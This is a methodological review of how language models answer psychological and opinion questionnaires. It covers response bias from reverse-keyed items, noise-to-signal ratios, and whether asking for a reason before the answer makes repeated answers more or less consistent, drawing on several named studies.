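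The same reasoning applies to differences between respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the correlation ρ between the two will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ will be positive. Leaving noise aside, and assuming that trait and bias are independent,

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²),

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of bias and trait across respondents. Rearranging this gives the share of variance due to bias, which is (1 + ρ)/2.

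The researchers gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item Big Five inventory and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The models ran at temperature zero, with each item in a fresh conversation and instructions to return only a valid answer. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias therefore accounted for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% of the variance between models. When the five models that always returned the same number were excluded, the models' correlations still ranged from +0.55 to +0.74.

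If the models answered purely at random, the forward and reverse means would instead be unrelated, ρ would be near zero, and the formula would return a share of about 50%. The models' biases were also stable in direction and size within the inventory, though some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Misunderstanding words such as "not" does not explain the pattern either, because the correlations hardly changed when the researchers kept only reverse-keyed items without a negation.

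Because the method compares variances across models, a trait that all the models share can look like response bias. If training had made every model highly and equally agreeable, trait variance would be small and the bias share large, even though each model was responding to the items. Meyer and colleagues found that the estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale, which counts against this explanation.

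The study also shows how a bias can look like a reliable trait. Cronbach's alpha, a standard reliability measure in psychology, is high when respondents who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the others. Among 29 personality and risk instruments, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on those where all or almost all items were forward-keyed, but below zero on balanced ones, reaching −0.52 on one task. As the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, the average correlation between items fell, much more consistently in models (r = −0.95) than in people (r = −0.41).

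Larger open models were only slightly less biased, and none of the correlations between size and bias was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models did better and matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Even so, the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 differed substantially depending on whether the researchers scored only forward-keyed or only reverse-keyed items.

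### Comparing noise with differences between models

Some researchers take stability across runs as evidence of a coherent profile. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian, with three runs at each of several temperatures. They measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Personality scores were very stable, and anxiety and depression scores were less so. The researchers concluded that the models had "coherent and relatively stable psychological patterns".

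Repeated runs at different temperatures cannot show that answers are meaningful, since a model that always chose the same option would look just as stable. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, also exaggerates instability on scales with low scores. A standard deviation of 2 is 3% of a mean of 60 but 50% of a mean of 4, which may partly explain why the symptom scales looked less stable. Fedorinina and colleagues advise caution with the largest coefficients.

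*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) examined a more demanding question, whether the noise in a model's answers is small compared with the differences between models. It used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Researchers often place language models on the same map to infer which cultures they resemble. The study asked 12 models ten survey questions, on topics such as happiness, trust and abortion, and told them to return only an answer, without reasoning.

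For each pair of a model and a question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

- **σ_seed** is the standard deviation over ten runs of one prompt with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the sampling.
- **σ_prompt** is the standard deviation over 30 prompts, which combined a neutral, friendly or combative tone with ten ways of telling the model that it was a person.
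- **σ_culture** is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 valid pairs (42%) and exceeded 2 in 14 of them. The median was 0.87. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a median ratio of 0.00. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distances between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

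The count of 49 depends partly on adding the two noise terms. If both are 0.8 and the signal is 1.2, adding them gives a ratio of 1.6/1.2, or 1.33. Independent sources of noise normally combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give 1.13/1.2, or 0.94. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition as an upper bound, so some pairs just above 1 would fall below it under the other formula. Claude Sonnet 4.6's true ratios could be higher than reported, because the researchers ran it at deterministic settings, which made its sampling noise zero.

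A ratio above 1 means that one answer to one prompt is weak evidence of how a model differs from the others. An average over many prompts can still be informative, because averaging reduces independent noise. A high ratio does not show that the answers are random, since a model that reliably changes its answer with the tone of the prompt also has a large σ_prompt.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee that answers are meaningful either. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral and Phi-3-mini always gave the maximum of 10 when asked how justifiable homosexuality is, and the ratio is the same whether they were responding to the question's content or favoring the number 10. The median ratio for that question was fairly low, at 0.57, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of the other 29 prompts differently from the first. Nguyen and Ahmad describe their ratio as a check of reliability, not validity.

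The researchers treated refusals separately. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Counting these refusals as zero variation would have made them look like perfectly reliable answers.

### A wellbeing questionnaire under changed prompts

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked whether models' self-reports look random or internally consistent. Their second experiment used the Ryff scale, a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing that covers autonomy, environmental mastery, personal growth, positive relations, purpose in life and self-acceptance. They reworded items that mentioned, for example, colleagues, social life or bodily emotions to make them applicable to a language model.

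The prompt presented one statement and asked for a number from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). It told the model to respond "as yourself, not as a simulated persona", and not to say what it thought an AI should say. It then said, "You may include a brief explanation after the number, if relevant."

The prompt therefore made reasons optional for every item and placed them after the number, so they could not normally affect it. Tagliabue and Dung wanted the explanations as qualitative material and based their analysis mainly on the numbers. They did not run a version without the invitation to explain, so the experiment cannot show whether giving reasons makes answers more consistent.

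Most of the models they tried first refused to answer, some of them 80–100% of the time. The final study used Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Hermes 3, a model based on Llama 3.1 70B. Every item went to the model in a separate call, with no memory of earlier answers. Each model completed the questionnaire once at temperature 0 and 20 times at 0.7, under the original prompt and under five altered ones:

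- **Code block.** The model had to return its whole reply as a Python string in a code block.
- **Symbols.** It had to end every sentence with a random mathematical symbol.
- **Flowers.** It had to put a flower emoji after every word.
- **Dialogue.** Before the item, it had to rate how suitable a fictional conversation was for a national newspaper. In the conversation, two people on a park bench confided their self-doubt to each other.
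- **Cats.** A system prompt told it to assume that it disliked cats.

The researchers scored each questionnaire by reversing 21 of the 42 answers and adding up all 42. Totals could range from 42 to 294, with higher totals indicating greater wellbeing. The table gives the mean totals at temperature 0.7. An asterisk marks a mean that did not differ statistically significantly from the original prompt's.

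| Prompt | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 177.7 | 170.3 | 210.0 | 160.7 |
| Code block | 204.0 | 190.6 | 212.6* | 165.2* |
| Symbols | 194.1 | 172.2* | 194.4 | 173.4 |
| Flowers | 199.1 | 175.0 | no valid result | 182.9 |
| Dialogue | 198.7 | 202.2 | 253.1 | 167.3 |
| Cats | 195.5 | 198.0 | 235.7 | 154.7 |

Sixteen of the 19 valid comparisons were significant, so the reports were not stable under changes that left the statements untouched. For Opus 4, the code block raised the total by 26 points, or about 0.6 points per item on the seven-point scale. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups, was 5.7. It was this large because runs of the same prompt varied little, with a standard deviation of under 5 points.

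Tagliabue and Dung also tested whether the answers within a run were consistent. A subscale passed if its seven answers, after reversal, had a standard deviation below 2, and a run passed if at least four of its six subscales did. In most conditions, every run passed. The exceptions were Sonnet 3.7 with the dialogue, where 92.1% of runs passed, and Hermes 3 with the flowers, where 66.7% did. The researchers excluded Sonnet 3.7 from the flower condition because it refused so many items.

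The authors concluded that the experiment had not measured one stable state of wellbeing, but that the answers had shifted in patterns. Each prompt produced its own coherent profile, and most of the changes for a given model went in the same direction. They compared this to turning a radio dial slightly and getting a different but fully formed station. They did not know what caused the shifts and allowed that some patterns might be statistical artefacts.

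The consistency rule excludes uniformly random choice in most conditions, but it does not exclude response bias. If a model chose uniformly at random from 1 to 7, roughly 36% to 68% of its runs would pass, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. The chance of all 20 runs passing would be less than 1 in 2,000. But a model biased toward always answering 4 would pass every time, and so would one that always answered 3, because reverse scoring turns its answers into 3s and 5s.

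The totals are more informative. Giving the same answer c to every item produces a total of 21c + 21(8 − c) = 168, and random answers also average 168, with a standard deviation of about 13 between runs. Sonnet 3.7's total of 253 in the dialogue condition is far above this. To score that high, the model must agree with favourable statements about itself and disagree with unfavourable ones, which neither random answering nor a constant bias would produce. However, a habit of picking whichever answer sounds healthier would give the same result, and the reverse-keyed items cannot distinguish that habit from a report of wellbeing.

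Under the original prompt, the other three models scored within ten points of 168. They may often have chosen the neutral 4, as Tagliabue and Dung expected of models trained to express uncertainty about themselves. If extra instructions moved these models from the midpoint to favourable answers, that would explain why nearly all the totals rose together, and there would be no need to assume several distinct profiles. But strong answers that cancel out can also add up to 168. Counting the 4s under each prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.

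### What each kind of answering predicts

The table lists the result each kind of answering would produce on its own. Real models can mix them, for example when a position bias decides the answer only on items where the model otherwise favors no option.

| Test | Random answering | Response bias | Indifference | Context-dependent answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one prompt with sampling | Agreement near 1/k on every item | High agreement if the bias is strong | Low agreement on some items, high on others | Often high agreement |
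| Compare the spread with even choice | Even on every item | One position, label or direction dominates | Even only on items without a clear preference | Differs from item to item |
| Reverse the options | Still even | A position bias changes the answer, a preference for an option's wording does not | Order may decide the close items | Little change unless the order itself acts as context |
| Pair items with their opposites | No relation between the two answers | The same answer to both | Often neutral or unrelated answers | Opposite answers under any one prompt |
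| Leave the statement blank | No change in the spread | The same option as for real statements | Little change on close items, clear change on others | Clear change |
| Offer a neutral option | Chosen about as often as any other | Chosen only if the bias favours it | Chosen often | Chosen mainly where the context leads to it |
| Change the surrounding text | Still even | Usually the same option | Close items flip without a common direction | Repeatable shifts, often across many items |

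## How asking for a reason acts on the choice

When a model must give a reason before answering, it writes one of many possible reasons and then selects an option. Chance can still affect both steps. Whether answers become steadier depends on how much the reasons vary between runs and how strongly each reason determines the choice.

### From the first word to the option

Suppose an invented item, "I plan a task before I start it", has only two options, "agree" and "disagree". In the direct-choice format, the software draws one of the two options. In the reason-first format, it first draws the opening word of the reason, which might be "A", as in "A plan exposes gaps early", or "Short", as in "Short tasks hardly need a plan". The probabilities for each later word depend on the item and everything written so far. When the reason is complete, the model's probabilities for the two options depend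 on the reason as well as the item.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write the probability of a particular reason followed by a particular answer as the product of these two steps. Adding up over all the reasons the model could write gives the probability of the answer:

P(answer | item) = Σ P(reason | item) × P(answer | item, reason).

P(reason | item) is the chance that the model writes a particular reason in response to an item, and P(answer | item, reason) is the chance that it then gives a particular answer.

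The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that in direct choice the model agrees with probability 0.70, so two runs match with probability 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58. In the reason-first format, the model writes either a reason for planning (Type A), after which it agrees with probability 0.98, or a reason against planning (Type B), after which it agrees with probability 0.05.

| | Direct choice | Type A in 60% of runs | Type A in 95% of runs |
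|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "agree" | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Repeat agreement | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Repeat agreement if both runs had the same reason | – | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In both reason-first cases, the written reason almost completely determines the model's answer. But with a 60–40 mix of reasons, its answers are less stable than in direct choice. With these numbers, the reason-first format gives more stable answers only if type A appears in more than 70% of runs or in fewer than 27%.

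Debevc and colleagues used the law of total variance to separate prompt sensitivity from sampling noise, and it also applies here. If "agree" counts as 1 and "disagree" as 0, the variance in the 60–40 case is 0.238. Differences between reasons account for 0.208 of this, and the uncertainty that remains after each reason accounts for 0.031. A researcher who kept one reason fixed and repeated only the last step would miss 87% of the variance.

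### How firmly a reason settles the answer

There is some evidence that models are more certain after writing a reason. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models grade texts from 1 to 9, with or without first writing a brief explanation. On one benchmark, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities over the grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.039 after an explanation and 0.103 without one. The researchers generated each explanation by greedy decoding, so the lower figure describes the spread after a single explanation and excludes the variation that sampling different explanations would add.

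The effect is probably weaker on items where the model has no clear preference. Wan and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards an option from the probabilities of its direct answers, and had four other models vote on which answer each written reason supported. Their main analysis covered Mistral 7B on common-sense questions. When the model leaned strongly towards an option, its reasons were shorter and more often supported that option. When it leaned only weakly, it changed its answer more often and more often chose an option its reason did not support.

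These questions had correct answers, and the results are correlations. If questionnaire items behave the same way, asking for a reason will mostly produce the same answer on items where the model's answers were already stable. On close items, where answers given without a reason vary most, both the reasons and the step from reason to answer would be less predictable.

The answer a model favours can also change several times while it writes. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical reasoning traces at successive points, generated 128 completions from each point and counted how many reached the correct answer. They analysed traces that ended correctly, on problems the model did not always solve. The chance of success rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of these traces, depending on the model. In 20% of the traces from the smallest Qwen2.5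 model, it jumped only at the very end, which the researchers attribute almost entirely to guessing. A model can therefore give a reason before its answer even when the reason did not lead to that answer.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a method that replaces one token at a time with a likely alternative and samples the rest of the text again. The distribution of final answers can change abruptly at a single token. In the invented reason, "though" could be such a token, because it turns the sentence from the benefits of planning to an objection.

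The same measurements would work for opinions, using the share of completions that end in "agree" instead of the share that are correct. In the 60–40 example, this share would be 0.61 before the model writes its first word and either 0.98 or 0.05 at the end.

### Why one greedy reason can mislead

At temperature 0 the model normally writes the same reason every time, and that reason may not be of the most common type. Suppose type A reasons start with one of three words, each with probability 0.20, while type B reasons all start with the same word, with probability 0.40. At temperature 0 the model picks the type B word and will almost certainly answer "disagree", although 61% of sampled runs would end in "agree".

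Libovický compared models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of Americans and found that sampling and greedy decoding gave very different results. When a Mistral model justified each answer first, its mean squared difference from the American averages (with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1) was 0.022 under sampling and 0.188 under greedy decoding. When it gave only scores, the difference was 0.041 under sampling and 0.094 under greedy decoding. He recommends dozens of samples per question.

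### Reasons written after the choice

In the choice-first format, the model writes its answer before its reason, so the reason cannot affect that answer. Formally, P(reason | item, answer) sums to 1 over all possible reasons, which leaves P(answer | item) unchanged. If a choice-first prompt produces different answers from a direct-choice prompt, the cause must be the wording of the request, which the model reads before it chooses, or hidden reasoning before the reply. A model may also revise its choice while explaining it, so the researcher has to decide in advance whether to count the first choice or the final one.

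A reason given after one answer can still affect the answer to the next question in the same conversation. Libovický asked all 143 questions in one conversation, so every justification could influence the answers that followed. These influences may make the answers in a run more coherent, but a chance remark early on can also bias many later answers.

Some models carry over reasoning that the researcher never sees. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.6 models reuse available reasoning from earlier turns by default. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* describes the same default for recent Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models. A transcript that contains only numbers can therefore omit reasons the model had available when it answered later items.

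### Variants of the prompt

A prompt can leave the reason open or prescribe its structure, for instance by asking for the single most relevant consideration. A prescribed structure should make reasons more similar between runs, and so concentrate P(reason | item), but it does not necessarily make the answers more consistent. If the prompt asks for one argument for and one against, every run may contain the same two arguments without strongly favoring either answer. If the model then agrees with the item with probability 0.61, two runs still give the same answer with probability 0.52, and all the variation now comes from P(answer | item, reason).

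The prompt can also ask for one reason per item or one for the whole questionnaire. A single reason given after the last item cannot affect any answer, but one given before the first item affects all of them, so averaging over items no longer removes the differences between reasons. Suppose nine items all have the probabilities of the 60–40 example. The share of items the model agrees with has a standard deviation between runs of 0.16 if each item gets an independent reason, and 0.46 if all items share one. With a shared reason, the answers within a run would look coherent, but the score would vary greatly between runs.

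Reasoning models often write traces that are longer than a prompted reason, and they can consider several arguments before settling on one. This should concentrate P(answer | item, reason) more on a single option. It is less clear whether different traces for the same item end with the same argument. If the prompt also requires a visible reason, the model writes the trace, then the reason and then the option. The model may already have settled on an option in the trace, and the visible reason then works much like a justification written after the choice.

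Researchers can change a trace directly if they control the software that runs the model. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) compares an empty trace, a single fixed sentence saying roughly that the model could answer without much thought, normal reasoning, and reasoning extended by adding the word "wait" when the model would have stopped. The empty trace removes the reason, and the fixed sentence gives every run the same reason with hardly any content. The longest traces gave the highest accuracy on all the tasks, but accuracy doesn't measure whether repeated answers agreed.

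Another variant, self-consistency, generates several traces and takes the most common answer. The vote happens after the model has answered, so it changes neither part of the formula. In the 60–40 example, a majority vote over five traces raises repeat agreement from 0.52 to 0.58, and a vote over 25 raises it to about 0.77. With type A in 95% of runs, five traces raise it to 0.99. A vote over five direct choices, at 0.70 each, would reach 0.73, so much of the benefit can come from voting rather than the reasons.

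Taking a majority vote across reasoning traces also hides minority answers. With enough traces, a model that agrees in 61% of runs appears to agree every time, which is harmful in a simulation meant to reproduce a divided population. If the model favors reasons for agreeing only because "agree" comes last in the list, voting makes that bias more stable.

### When the direct answer contains reasoning

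To measure the effect of giving a reason, researchers need a comparison in which the model gives none. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons between direct answers and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. In 16 of them, researchers did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answers too.

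The researchers gave 29 open-weight models, with up to 35 billion parameters, questions in mathematics, logic and language under three conditions:

- In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt asked the model to reason step by step.
- In the requested condition, it asked for only the final answer, without any working.
- In the forced condition, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and allowed at most 16 more tokens.

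Each condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, with any switchable reasoning mode turned off. Requested answers counted as long if they exceeded 16 tokens. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on each of the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% were long on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. A judge model found a reasoning step in 44% to 68% of the long answers, depending on the benchmark, and in at most 1% of the short ones. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the GSM8K answers were long.

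This reasoning made chain-of-thought look less useful than it was. On the MATH-500 questions that drew long requested answers, those answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers. The researchers separately tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over requested answers and 16.0 over forced ones. It gave long requested answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. If long answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, the gain over requested answers should be 21% of the 16.0 points, or 3.4 points, which is close to the 2.7 observed.

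In 18% to 21% of model pairs, changing the baseline also reversed which model gained more. Rewording the request for a final answer reversed the order in 13% of pairs on GSM8K, but in only 1% when the researchers used forced answers.

All these figures measure accuracy on questions with correct answers. Models may reason less spontaneously on questionnaire items, because these offer a few fixed options and require no calculation. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models showed an explicit reasoning step with their thinking mode off. Telling them to answer without any reasoning reduced the rate from 5.15% to 0.12% on yes/no questions and from 45.57% to 5.39% on multiple-choice questions. With the same instruction, the rate on open-ended mathematics problems was still 62.00%.

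The subject of the question also matters. Without the strict instruction, Qwen3-32B showed reasoning on 59.7% of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics but on only 4.1% of those in the humanities. This suggests that a strict instruction might work fairly well for opinion items, at least with models whose reasoning mode can be switched off.

Forcing the answer by starting the model's reply can also cause problems. When Lei and colleagues did this with four models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 12.75 points lower than under the strict instruction. The strict instruction had already removed most visible reasoning, so starting the reply probably did harm beyond the loss of reasoning. Some models put their reasoning inside the answer box or gave a second answer afterwards. One model in Ariel and colleagues' study did better when forced, answering 50.7% of MATH-500 questions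 correctly against 36.2% when simply asked, although it rarely wrote out any working.

Neither method guarantees a direct answer from the newest commercial models. Researchers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, according to OpenAI's documentation, or in Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic. Claude models from version 4.6 on also reject requests to continue a reply that the researcher has started. Anthropic provides at most a summary of the reasoning trace, and several of its models may refuse prompts meant to elicit their internal reasoning in the reply.

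This could distort a study of consistency, as the worked example shows. If repeat agreement is 0.58 for truly direct choice and 0.88 for the reason-first format, but a third of the supposedly direct answers follow a reason, measured agreement in the direct condition will be 0.65, and the measured benefit will shrink from 0.30 to 0.22. If every direct answer follows a hidden trace, the study measures only the effect of adding a visible reason to that trace.

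### What a fair test needs

Comparing the direct-choice and reason-first conditions cannot separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of a longer prompt or reply. Two further conditions would help separate these effects.

| Condition | What the model writes before choosing | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | Nothing | The starting point |
| Choice-first | Nothing, though the prompt requests a reason | The effect of the request |
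| Unrelated reason | A reason of similar length about another item | The effect of writing at length |
| Reason-first | A reason about the item | The effect of the reason's content |

All four should use the same model, items, option orders and temperature. An open-weight model with its reasoning mode off is best because the software can restrict the direct reply to valid options. This is less intrusive than starting the reply with a phrase the model might not have used. Where reasoning can't be switched off, the researcher should report how often it occurred before supposedly direct answers. This can be done without seeing the trace in OpenAI's interface, which reports the number of hidden reasoning tokens for each reply. Testing several wordings of each request would show whether the result depends on the phrasing.

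Every reason-first run needs a newly sampled reason, because reusing one removes variation that the format may have introduced. If one condition takes a vote over five answers, the others must too. Each item should have its own conversation unless the study is about carry-over between items. Refusals and invalid replies need separate counts in every condition, because a format that makes a model decline the difficult items will leave only the easier ones to compare.

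With an open-weight model, a researcher could also measure the two parts of the formula separately, for instance by sampling 50 reasons for an item and reading the probability of each option after each reason. The spread of these probabilities across the 50 reasons shows how much the answer depends on which reason the model writes, and the average uncertainty after a reason shows how much is left to chance when the model then chooses an option. This is impossible on Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. A test at several temperatures is also impossible, because these models accept only the default temperature.

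## Whether reasoning makes repeated answers agree

On personality and opinion questionnaires, models have mostly given less consistent answers when they reasoned first. The main evidence that reasoning makes answers more consistent comes from experiments in which models graded pieces of text. The studies differ in their tasks, prompts and measures, which helps to explain why their results disagree.

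### Personality items with reasoning switched on

The largest experiment on personality items is part of PERSIST, the study in which Tosato and colleagues shuffled questionnaire items into 250 orders. They used 71 items, 44 from the Big Five Inventory and 27 from the Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy with statements such as "Most people can be manipulated". The reasoning comparison covered five groups of models:

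- GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, at low, medium and high reasoning effort
- five Qwen 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning off and on
- two Qwen 3 models with 30 and 235 billion parameters that use only part of their network for each token, with reasoning off and on
- DeepSeek V3, which answers without a reasoning trace, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model of the same size
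- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning off and on

Each model completed the questionnaires 250 times per condition, except the Claude models, which completed them 70 times. The items came one at a time, in random order, in a running conversation. Most of PERSIST used temperature 0, but this comparison used 0.6 both with and without reasoning, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0.

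The prompt told the models to reply with a single digit and added "Don't overthink it". The replies therefore contained no written reasons, so the experiment tested the effect of a reasoning trace rather than the effect of requiring a justification.

For each item, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the answers across runs. On average, it rose with reasoning effort in GPT-OSS and was higher with reasoning than without it in the other four groups. All these differences were statistically significant, but the paper shows their size only in a chart. They could be significant and still small, because the tests combined results from many items. If the test for the group of five Qwen 3 models pooled all their items, for example, it compared 355 standard deviations with 355 others, enough to detect a small shift.

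Results were weaker in an earlier version of the study, in which Tosato and colleagues found no significant average change in variation on the original questionnaires (p = 0.109). Reasoning increased variation in the smallest and largest models, and a U-shaped curve fitted the data better than a straight line. Variation increased significantly (p = 0.016) on items they had rewritten for language models, such as "I generate lengthy, detailed responses" in place of "Is talkative". The increase was therefore not just due to asking models about human experiences. The published version added GPT-OSS and Claude to the comparison.

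### Confident answers that differ between runs

Tosato and colleagues also measured perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about its answer. It equals 1/p, where p is the probability of the answer, so an answer with probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 and one with probability 0.98 has a perplexity of 1.02. With more reasoning, perplexity generally fell in GPT-OSS and both groups of Qwen 3 models. The change was not significant for DeepSeek, and Claude's interface does not provide the probabilities.

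Reasoning can lower perplexity while making answers vary more across runs, because perplexity is calculated from the answer's probability after the trace is written and so doesn't reflect differences between traces. Suppose that without reasoning a model answers 4 with probability 0.70 and 3 with probability 0.30. The standard deviation across runs is 0.46, and the perplexity of a 4 is 1.43. Now suppose that with reasoning, 60% of traces favour a 4 and 40% favour a 2, and the model gives the favoured answer with probability 0.98. Perplexity falls to 1.02 in nearly every run, but the standard deviation rises to 0.98.

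Tosato and colleagues explain their result the same way. They suggest that models write different justifications in different runs and so reach different answers. They got the idea from looking through the traces, and do not report how similar the traces were or whether similar traces led to the same answer. The fall in perplexity supports part of the explanation. If the digit is almost certain by the time the model writes it, most of the disagreement must come from earlier in the text. But that earlier text also includes the previous items and the model's answers to them, which differed between runs too.

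### Item order and sampling

The experiment can't separate the effect of item order from the effect of sampling a new trace, because each run combined a new order with a new random sample. For example, an item's variance might be 0.20 without reasoning (0.16 from order and 0.04 from sampling) and 0.30 with reasoning. The increase could come from greater sensitivity to order (0.26 from order and 0.04 from sampling), or from noisier traces despite less sensitivity to order (0.10 from order and 0.20 from sampling). The standard deviation with reasoning would be 0.55 in both cases.

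PERSIST also shows that item order alone can have a substantial effect. At temperature 0 and without reasoning, even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 when only the order changed. The researchers did not run models with reasoning on at temperature 0, so there is no equivalent figure for them.

The same number of runs could have separated the effects of sampling and order. With 25 orders and ten runs of each, differences between runs of the same order would reflect sampling, and differences between the orders' averages would mostly reflect order. Even then, a random early answer could influence later ones in the same conversation.

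### DeepSeek-R1 with and without conversation history

In a separate experiment, conversation history strongly affected how often a reasoning model repeated its answers. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire three times, either with each item in a fresh conversation or with all earlier items and answers kept in the prompt. They counted the items on which a model gave the same answer all three times. Choosing at random among the five options would produce three matching answers on 4% of items.

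The main experiment used seven models without reasoning traces, and an appendix covers two versions of DeepSeek-R1. The smaller version is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the full model's reasoning.

| Model | Temperature | Same answer in all three runs, no history | Same answer in all three runs, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Not stated | 64.2% | 14.2% |
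| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Not stated | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 84.2% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | 70.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | 40.0% | 24.2% |

For the full R1 model, history reduced the number of items with three identical answers from 77 to 17, but it had the opposite effect on most of the models without reasoning traces. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the difference to "speculative overthinking", meaning that R1 overanalyses simple questions and follows several speculative lines of thought. When given a history, R1 sometimes looked for a pattern the user might expect, sometimes tried to match its previous answers and sometimes followed the majority of them. The researchers do not report how often it used each strategy.

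These results are weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because there was no version of R1 with reasoning turned off. R1's 64% without history is also hard to interpret because its temperature is missing. The other models scored 84% to 100% at temperature 0 and 40% to 90% when the temperature varied, so 64% is low compared with the first range but typical of the second. R1's 14% with history is lower than any of the seven models scored in either of these tests.

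Without history, many of R1's disagreements between runs cancelled out when the researchers averaged items into trait scores. The full model scored 93.6 without history and 70.2 with it on their measure of how closely the three runs' trait scores matched, where 100 means identical.

The reasoning comparison in PERSIST always included conversation history, so the CAPE result also raises the possibility that some of the extra variation in PERSIST comes from models reasoning about their earlier answers. If so, giving each item its own conversation would remove that variation.

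### Opinion items with a required reason

*Think Again!*, by Kour, Nakash and colleagues at IBM (2025), is the most direct test of requiring a reason. They wrote a survey on 20 topics, including immigration, free speech and lifestyle preferences, with 12 to 38 items on each. Every item had five ordered options and an option to refuse. They gave ten models three kinds of prompt. The direct prompt asked for only the letter of an option, and the reason-first prompt asked for reasoning and then the letter. The self-reflection prompt showed the model its own reasoning and answer and asked it to reconsider.

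Each model answered every item five times at its default settings. The researchers coded the five ordered options as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and calculated a reliability score for each item:

r = 1 − (average difference between two runs) / 2.

The score is 1 if all runs agree, and a disagreement of one step on the scale between two runs costs that pair 0.25.

| Model | Direct | Reason-first | Self-reflection |
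|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Large | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Reliability was lower in nine of the ten models when they were asked to give a reason for each answer. If reasons had no effect and the models were independent, at least nine would move in the same direction only about 2% of the time. The average drop was small, at 0.02. Excluding refusals, the average distance between two of GPT-4o's repeated answers grew from about 0.32 to 0.40 steps on the five-point scale. Asking the models to reconsider lowered reliability further in seven cases.

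Kour and colleagues checked whether the models had simply given more invalid answers or refusals, and found no consistent increase. They suggest that reasoning may bring out conflicts between considerations or may differ from run to run, but they did not test either explanation.

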